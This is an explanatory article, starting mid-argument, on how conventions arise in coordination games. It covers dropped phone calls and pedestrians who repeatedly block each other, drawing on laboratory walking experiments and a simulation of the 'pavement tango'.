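Suppose the custom is that husbands own everything, but a share x of men propose joint ownership by mistake. Women then do better by proposing it too if 3x is more than 1 − x, that is, if x exceeds one-quarter. Now suppose joint ownership is the custom, but a share x of women mistakenly agree to let husbands own everything. Men then gain by demanding everything only if 5x is more than 3(1 − x), so x must exceed three-eighths. It therefore takes more mistakes to upset joint ownership than to upset ownership by husbands, so joint ownership prevails in the long run.

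### How a difference between the roles becomes a rule

Dropped calls pose a different problem, because one person must call back while the other waits. Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, imagines a large population whose members do not at first notice who made the original call. If more than half of them call back, waiting works better, and if fewer than half do, calling back works better. As people learn from experience, the share who call back settles at one-half. Half of all attempts to resume a call then fail, as they would if everyone decided by tossing a coin.

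Now suppose they begin to notice who made the call, and that by chance 55 per cent of callers ring back but only 50 per cent of the people they called do. The people who were called then succeed 55 per cent of the time by waiting, so more of them learn to wait. Callers then succeed more often by ringing back, so more of them do. The small difference grows until all callers ring back and everyone else waits. If callers had initially been less likely to ring back than the people they called, the opposite rule would have developed.

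Chance may not have been needed to establish Oberlin's rule that the original caller calls back. Sugden suggests that if both people always tried to call back immediately, the original caller would often get through first, because they had the number to hand. Most of the calls that resumed smoothly would then have fitted the rule before anyone had thought of it.

### Many ways to follow a precedent

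Both models assume that people agree on what counts as doing the same thing again, but Lewis shows that they may not. Suppose Anna rang Ben yesterday, the line dropped, and she called back. Today Ben rings Anna and the line drops again. The precedent could be that Anna calls back or that the original caller does. If Anna follows the first and Ben the second, both call and find the line engaged.

A walker's past experience can fit two rules that later conflict. Suppose Anna always passes people on her way to work by keeping close to the shop fronts, which are on her right. "Keep right" and "keep to the shops" both describe what has worked. But when she walks home along the same pavement, the shop fronts are on her left, so she would follow the two rules on different sides.

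Every past success can be described in countless ways, including odd ones such as "keep right until today and left from tomorrow". Goyal and Janssen raised this problem for players who learn by Bayes' rule, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sugden extends it to nearly every model of learning in games. The walkers in the simple version of Young's model avoid the problem only because they already sort everyone they remember into left-keepers and right-keepers.

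Lewis argues that people ignore most of the possible descriptions of a precedent and tend to notice the same few. More precedents also rule out some descriptions. Once Anna has made some of the calls and received others, "Anna calls back" no longer fits them all, but "the caller calls back" still does.

Sugden builds on this reply by imagining two versions of Oberlin. In one, the last ten dropped calls that a resident remembers all fit the rule that the caller calls back. In the other, they all fit the rule that the caller calls back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays, and the other person calls back on other days. Both patterns are equally regular, but the resident is much more likely to notice the first and expect it to continue, so it is more likely to become a convention.

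The philosopher Brian Skyrms thinks that chance can select a convention without salience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That works in a model where people can notice only one difference, such as who made the call. Sugden answers that real encounters differ in so many ways that a chance pattern would probably disappear before enough people had noticed it, unless they were already inclined to see it. In *Salience as an emergent property*, Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui (2012) add that this inclination may come from learning. In their model, people repeat actions that resemble past successes, which favours conventions based on similarities that people recognise reliably.

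The reply depends on people noticing much the same similarities, not on any rule of logic, so it is most convincing within a group whose members have had similar experiences. Sugden gives the example of two drivers approaching a crossroads. In some places the first to arrive goes first, in others the driver on the more important road, and in others the driver coming from the right. A visitor who has watched several cars cross may still not know which rule the local drivers are following.

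## What has been measured in pedestrians

Two strangers who meet head-on may share a convention, differ in patience or choose at random, and how often they block each other depends on which of these is true. Helbing calculates the rate in *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians* for people who choose sides independently and try again with the same odds after every failure. If each walker passes on the right with probability p, an attempt fails with probability 2p(1 − p). When both sides are equally popular, half of attempts fail and the walkers need 2 attempts on average. If each walker goes right 70 per cent of the time, 42 per cent of attempts still fail, and the average falls only to 1.7.

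Real pedestrians seem to do much better. *Physics-based modeling and data representation of pedestrian pairwise interactions* (Corbetta, Meeusen and colleagues, 2018) is based on about 5 million paths recorded over six months in the main walkway of Eindhoven station in the Netherlands. The researchers picked out tens of thousands of cases in which two people walking in opposite directions had to avoid each other, with nobody else involved. The two people adjusted their paths continuously as they approached and rarely bumped into each other. Researchers therefore have to explain why pavement tangos are uncommon as well as why they happen.

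### Blocking in the laboratory

In *Hesitant avoidance while walking* (Honma, Koyama and Kawamura, 2015), 17 pairs of Japanese students who were strangers to each other walked towards one another. For the first four steps, they looked at each other's faces and stepped on marked spots in time with a sound that played every half second. They then entered a free zone, where they had to pass each other without colliding. In half of the trials, the experimenter had told each walker beforehand which side to take, and in the rest the walkers had to work it out for themselves.

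Honma and colleagues counted a wrong-way move whenever a walker started towards one side but passed on the other. The false start had to be larger than the walker's normal sway, which averaged 15 millimetres. Walkers made 57 wrong-way moves when they had to choose a side and none when the sides were assigned, out of 272 chances in each case (136 encounters with two walkers in each). They also spent longer in the free zone when they had to choose. No walkers touched each other.

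The same people walked in the same corridor both times, so clumsiness cannot explain the difference. They made wrong-way moves only when they did not know which side the other walker would take, as one would expect in a coordination game. Between 29 and 57 of the 136 encounters (21 to 42 per cent) contained at least one of the 57 wrong-way moves. This is a range because both walkers could make one in the same encounter.

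The experimenters also varied the timing of the sounds. The two walkers heard them either at the same moment, which put them in step, or 200 milliseconds apart. The free zone was either 20 centimetres or 2 metres long, and the walkers started on the same foot or on different feet. Wrong-way moves were more common when the walkers were in step. The length of the zone and the choice of foot made no clear difference by themselves, but walking in step with a long free zone and different starting feet was worse than the other combinations.

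Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, suggest a mechanical reason why it might matter which foot each walker moves. When Anna and Ben face each other, her left foot and his right foot are on the same side of the corridor. Suppose each steps out towards the side of the foot they are moving. If she is moving her left foot and he his right, they go to the same side and block each other. If both are moving their left feet, they go to opposite sides and pass. Starting on the same foot would then work like a shared label, although neither walker knew which foot the other had started on.

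### Following the other person

In the basic model, both walkers choose a side before either can see the other's choice. The timing of the wrong-way moves does not fit this very well. In those cases, the second walker began to move sideways an average of 509 milliseconds after the first. If both had picked a side at the same moment, the gap should have been close to zero when they were in step and about 200 milliseconds when they were not.

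Half a second is long enough to see a step and respond to it, since Sato and colleagues take 150 milliseconds as a typical time for people to detect a change and adjust their walking. So the second walker could often have seen the first one step out, and still went to the same side. Honma and colleagues conclude that the second walker was following the first, much as people fall into step without meaning to. They suggest that the tendency to match other people's movements, which helps in many shared tasks, also makes people block each other.

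But following cannot be the usual response. Suppose Ben copies Anna's side in a fifth of encounters and picks a side at random in the rest. They would then block each other 60 per cent of the time, more often than if he had never looked at her. The students in the experiment did better than that, so most of them must have used what they saw to go the other way.

The half-second gap is almost exactly the time between two steps in this experiment, so the second walker may have chosen a side at the same time as the first and carried out the choice one step later. The average gap makes it likely that the second walker followed the first in at least some encounters, but in others the two may have chosen simultaneously.

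### How often walkers hesitate

Sato and colleagues repeated the experiment in Jena, Germany, with 45 pairs and a few changes. The walkers kept their own rhythm, the free zone was 20 or 80 centimetres long, and each pair met 40 times with no instructions about which side to take. The researchers defined *mutual hesitation* as both walkers moving sideways in the same direction, almost in unison, while still in each other's way. It occurred in 9.2 per cent of encounters in the short zone and 8.3 per cent in the long one.

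These percentages are not comparable with those from Japan, because a false start by one person is not the same as two people moving together. But they are far below the 50 per cent expected if each person chose a side by tossing a coin. By Helbing's formula, pedestrians choosing independently would fail only 9 per cent of the time if about 95 per cent of their choices were for the same side.

Sato and colleagues found no clear rise or fall in hesitation over the trials. If each pair had soon settled on a side by repeating what had worked before, hesitation would have been common in the first few encounters and rare afterwards. The researchers cannot rule out that some pairs developed habits, but the low rate of hesitation more likely comes from something that walkers do afresh in each encounter.

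The two experiments gave different results for distance. Honma and colleagues found the most trouble in the two-metre zone, at least when the walkers were in step and on different feet, and they argue that extra time gives people more opportunity to predict each other wrongly. In a pilot study for the Jena experiment, hesitation was rarer with free zones of 140 and 200 centimetres, because people sorted out the conflict too easily. The enforced rhythm may explain these conflicting results, since walkers who keep their own pace will seldom stay exactly in step, and any difference between them becomes clearer over a longer approach.

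### What walkers read from each other

People can often tell where an oncoming walker is about to go. Nummenmaa, Hyona and Hietanen (2009), in *I'll Walk This Way*, showed people an animated man walking straight towards them on a street. He either looked to one side throughout or suddenly shifted his gaze to one side. The viewers looked towards the opposite side and chose to pass him there. They evidently took his gaze as a sign of where he was going.

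Kvetnoy, Suchojad and colleagues point out in *The role of gaze cues in social wayfinding* that these viewers only pressed a button to state their choice and did not walk. They also note that two later studies found no effect of gaze on the paths people took. They then had ten people in virtual-reality headsets walk around a virtual man, 72 times each. When he looked to one side, they overwhelmingly passed on the other. But he stayed where he was, so they did not have to coordinate with him.

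A 2022 study by Murakami and colleagues, summarised by Sato and colleagues, gave a different result for two real walkers approaching each other head-on. Walkers coordinated worse when using a phone, but not when sunglasses hid their eyes. They apparently need to pay attention to each other, but not to see each other's eyes.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the head matters more than the eyes. The virtual man turned his head as well as his eyes, and sunglasses leave the head in full view. Sato and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they compared smooth and hesitant encounters over the last second before either walker moved sideways. In hesitant encounters, the walkers kept their heads turned more directly towards each other. This difference was already present 0.43 seconds before the first sideways move in the short zone, and 0.31 seconds before it in the longer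 one. Differences in the shoulders and hips appeared only in the longer zone, and only in the last 0.13 seconds or less.

This is a correlation, so an early turn of the head may not make the encounter go smoothly. People who have already made up their minds may turn their heads sooner. Sato and colleagues suggest testing this by hiding walkers' heads from each other or by manipulating the heads of virtual walkers.

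Even a clear signal does not help if both people send it at the same time. If Anna and Ben both glance at the north side of the pavement at once, each concludes that the other is going north, so both go south and block each other there. If Anna glances first, Ben can respond to her, and they pass. Signals therefore make encounters easier by giving walkers another chance to act differently, but both walkers can still make the same choice.

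Engineers use the same cues for robots that have to pass people. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* (2025) examines one such cue and reviews earlier work. Tomizawa and Shibata found that a robot is less likely to collide with a person if it avoids them on the side opposite their landing foot. Jakobowsky and colleagues found that gaze communicates direction effectively, whether a robot or a person is approaching.

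### Which side people take

Walkers could also avoid blocking each other by habitually passing on the same side. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009) looked for such a habit among 40 people in a corridor in Bordeaux. Participants walked up and down alone, past someone standing in the middle, or past someone coming the other way. They slightly preferred to pass the standing person on the right, and this preference was considerably stronger when both people were walking.

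The game suggests why this might happen. Suppose that each walker goes right 60 per cent of the time, and pairs who block each other choose again until they pass. The share of pairs who eventually pass on the right is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69 per cent.

Two right-goers get through more often than two left-goers, and everyone else has to choose again. When one person stands still, every choice succeeds, so the share stays at 60 per cent. (These figures illustrate the effect and do not come from the experiment.)

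Moussaïd and colleagues interpret the preference as a convention that grew from a small majority, as in Young's model. This would explain why the preferred side differs between regions. Helbing's model also predicts that no side preference will develop for overtaking, because the person in front does not have to do anything and so there is nothing to coordinate. The slight preference around a standing person in Bordeaux may be a habit that people carry over into situations where they do not need it.

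The side pedestrians prefer does not always match the side cars drive on. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) cites reports that pedestrians keep right in continental Europe and left in Japan and Korea. It also gives the example of London, where cars drive on the left but lanes of pedestrians formed more on the right. *ACME* (2026), which describes a set of recordings for training robots, lists the United States, Spain and Germany as places where people prefer the right, and Singapore, Japan and India as places where they prefer the left. In those six countries, the preferred side matches the traffic. Both works describe these national habits in general terms, without counting how many people follow them.

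The measured preferences for one side are modest. In *Go left or right* (2019), people crossed a circle to reach the point opposite their start, and 68.75 per cent of detours were to the right. If two people with that preference met head-on and chose sides independently, they would still block each other 43 per cent of the time. *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019) reports that between 53 and 63 per cent of walkers in Japan turned left to get round an obstacle in a symmetrical corridor. The largest majority was 20 out of 32, and tossing 32 fair coins would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

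In the circle experiments, a few people strongly preferred one side, including one who went left every time. Most people went sometimes left and sometimes right, so the overall figure did not come from a mixture of people who always went left and people who always went right. This variation lets people get past each other if they get stuck.

A weak preference for one side helps more in a crowd than among a few walkers. Moussaïd and colleagues filmed 2,670 pedestrians in a shopping street in Bordeaux, where people walking in opposite directions separated into lanes. Their simulations reproduced the lanes when each walker had a slight preference for the right. Once lanes form, people meet head-on less often. In simulations with few walkers, the lanes largely disappeared because the preference grows through repeated encounters.

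It may also be hard to change which side people pass on without telling them to. Mikawa, Fukiage and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Visual Motion Patterns for Pedestrian Guidance with Multi-Display Signage*, set up screens with sideways-moving stripes in a Tokyo museum. One of their two studies covered 14,420 people over 16 days in a space where visitors walked in both directions. When everyone was going the same way, where people walked differed slightly with the direction of the stripes. When people met, the side they passed on did not differ significantly between the stripes and ordinary advertisements.

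### A simulation of the pavement tango

*A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) combines signals, personal differences and side preferences in a computer simulation of two people walking towards each other on a pavement 2.5 metres wide. Each walker has a definite plan for the next seven seconds but is unsure whether the other will continue in the same direction, pass on the left or pass on the right. Each revises how likely left and right seem as the other moves, but needs about half a second to notice a change in direction or speed.

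The simulation uses the plan and the belief to calculate how risky the encounter seems to the walker, based mainly on how likely the two are to come uncomfortably close. Walkers keep their plan until this risk exceeds a personal threshold, then make a safer one, which may mean changing sides. Suppose Anna and Ben both move north, and for a moment neither notices the other's move. Then the risk becomes too high for both, so both plan to go south and are in each other's way again.

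Siebinga ran the simulation 100 times in each of five settings. The table shows the number of runs in which both walkers changed their high-level plan at least twice, counting the first move away from the middle as a change. It also shows the number of collisions, in which the walkers' centres came within 25 centimetres of each other.

| Setting | Repeated blocking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical: both in the middle, same threshold | 6 | 2 |
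| Each starts 10 cm off centre, on different sides | 0 | 0 |
| Different risk thresholds (0.6 and 0.7) | 0 | 0 |
| Both expect the other on the same hand | 3 | 0 |
| Opposed expectations | 26 | 25 |

Small differences between the walkers' thresholds were enough to prevent repeated blocking. The more cautious walker usually moved out of the way first, and the other sometimes did not need to move at all. This resembles the game in which one player runs out of patience before the other. Siebinga reports that in 2014 Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in videos of real pedestrians. When few people were around, usually only one of the two stepped aside.

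The results for expectations are more mixed. Opposed expectations clearly made things worse, because they sent both walkers to the same side of the pavement. Shared expectations reduced the count only from 6 to 3, and a difference that large would arise by chance about half the time if they had no effect. Siebinga sees the results as support for the idea that cultural norms play a part. But Siebinga built the expectations into the simulation, so the results show how such norms would affect simulated walkers like these and don't measure how strongly they affect real ones.

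Even in the symmetrical setting, the simulated walkers did better than players who toss coins. Both walkers changed sides in 6 per cent of simulated encounters, compared with 17 per cent for coin-tossers. Two coin-tossers block each other half the time, and in a third of those cases they both switch before one of them switches alone. Unlike the coin-tossers, the simulated walkers can respond to each other's movements. But they cannot speak or wave each other through, as real people would, which is probably why so many runs with opposed expectations ended in a collision.

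Siebinga had no recordings of real pavement tangos to compare with the simulation. Researchers have tracked many pedestrians in laboratories and on streets, but none of the studies Siebinga consulted reported a tango. One researcher told an interviewer that he had tried and failed to reproduce the tango in a laboratory. An experiment by Honma and colleagues came close, but its count included cases in which only one of the two walkers hesitated. They also filmed real pavement tangos from a footbridge in Tokyo and saw ten in four hours. They do not report how many people passed below, so the rate per pedestrian is unknown.

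### Movements are also messages

Pedestrians adjust their paths continuously rather than in rounds, and each can partly infer where the other is going from the beginning of a step. Anna can start towards the north side, see Ben doing the same and turn back before either has blocked the other.

In some extra trials in the Jena study, screens told each walker which way to go just as they entered the free zone, and half of the time the instructions sent both to the same side. These pairs would have been certain to block each other in the game, but some of them coordinated well enough that their paths did not overlap. They seem to have noticed the conflict and corrected it while walking.

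Pedestrians do have to choose between two sides, as the model assumes, and the model's main error is in the timing. Moussaïd and colleagues found that walkers mostly kept their speed and changed direction slightly when the other person was off to one side. They slowed down markedly only when the other person was straight ahead and they had to decide between left and right. A compromise doesn't help there, because going halfway to either side means walking into the other person.

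The prediction about symmetry also holds without rounds. If Anna and Ben watch each other continuously, respond by the same rule and have the same delay, they make matching corrections at the same time. This fits the finding that students who walked in step made more wrong-way moves. It would also explain why small differences help. A delay of 200 milliseconds reduced the number of wrong-way moves in the laboratory, and a shift of 10 centimetres in each starting position eliminated repeated blocking in the simulation. Differences of this size must be very common on a real pavement.

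The evidence on shared expectations is strong only for walkers who were told what to do, as in the trials with assigned sides. None of these experiments compared pairs who shared a habit with pairs who had opposite habits. Moussaïd and colleagues warn that crowds that mix people with different side preferences, for example at international sports events, could move less efficiently. Researchers could test this in pairs by having walkers from places with different habits meet in a corridor like the one in Japan.

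Helbing's failure rate of one-half does not describe ordinary encounters, because walkers who can see each other do not choose independently. It might still describe the few pairs who are already stuck, but nobody appears to have counted how many times in a row they block each other. At the rate seen from the footbridge in Tokyo, a camera would need about 80 hours to record 200 cases.
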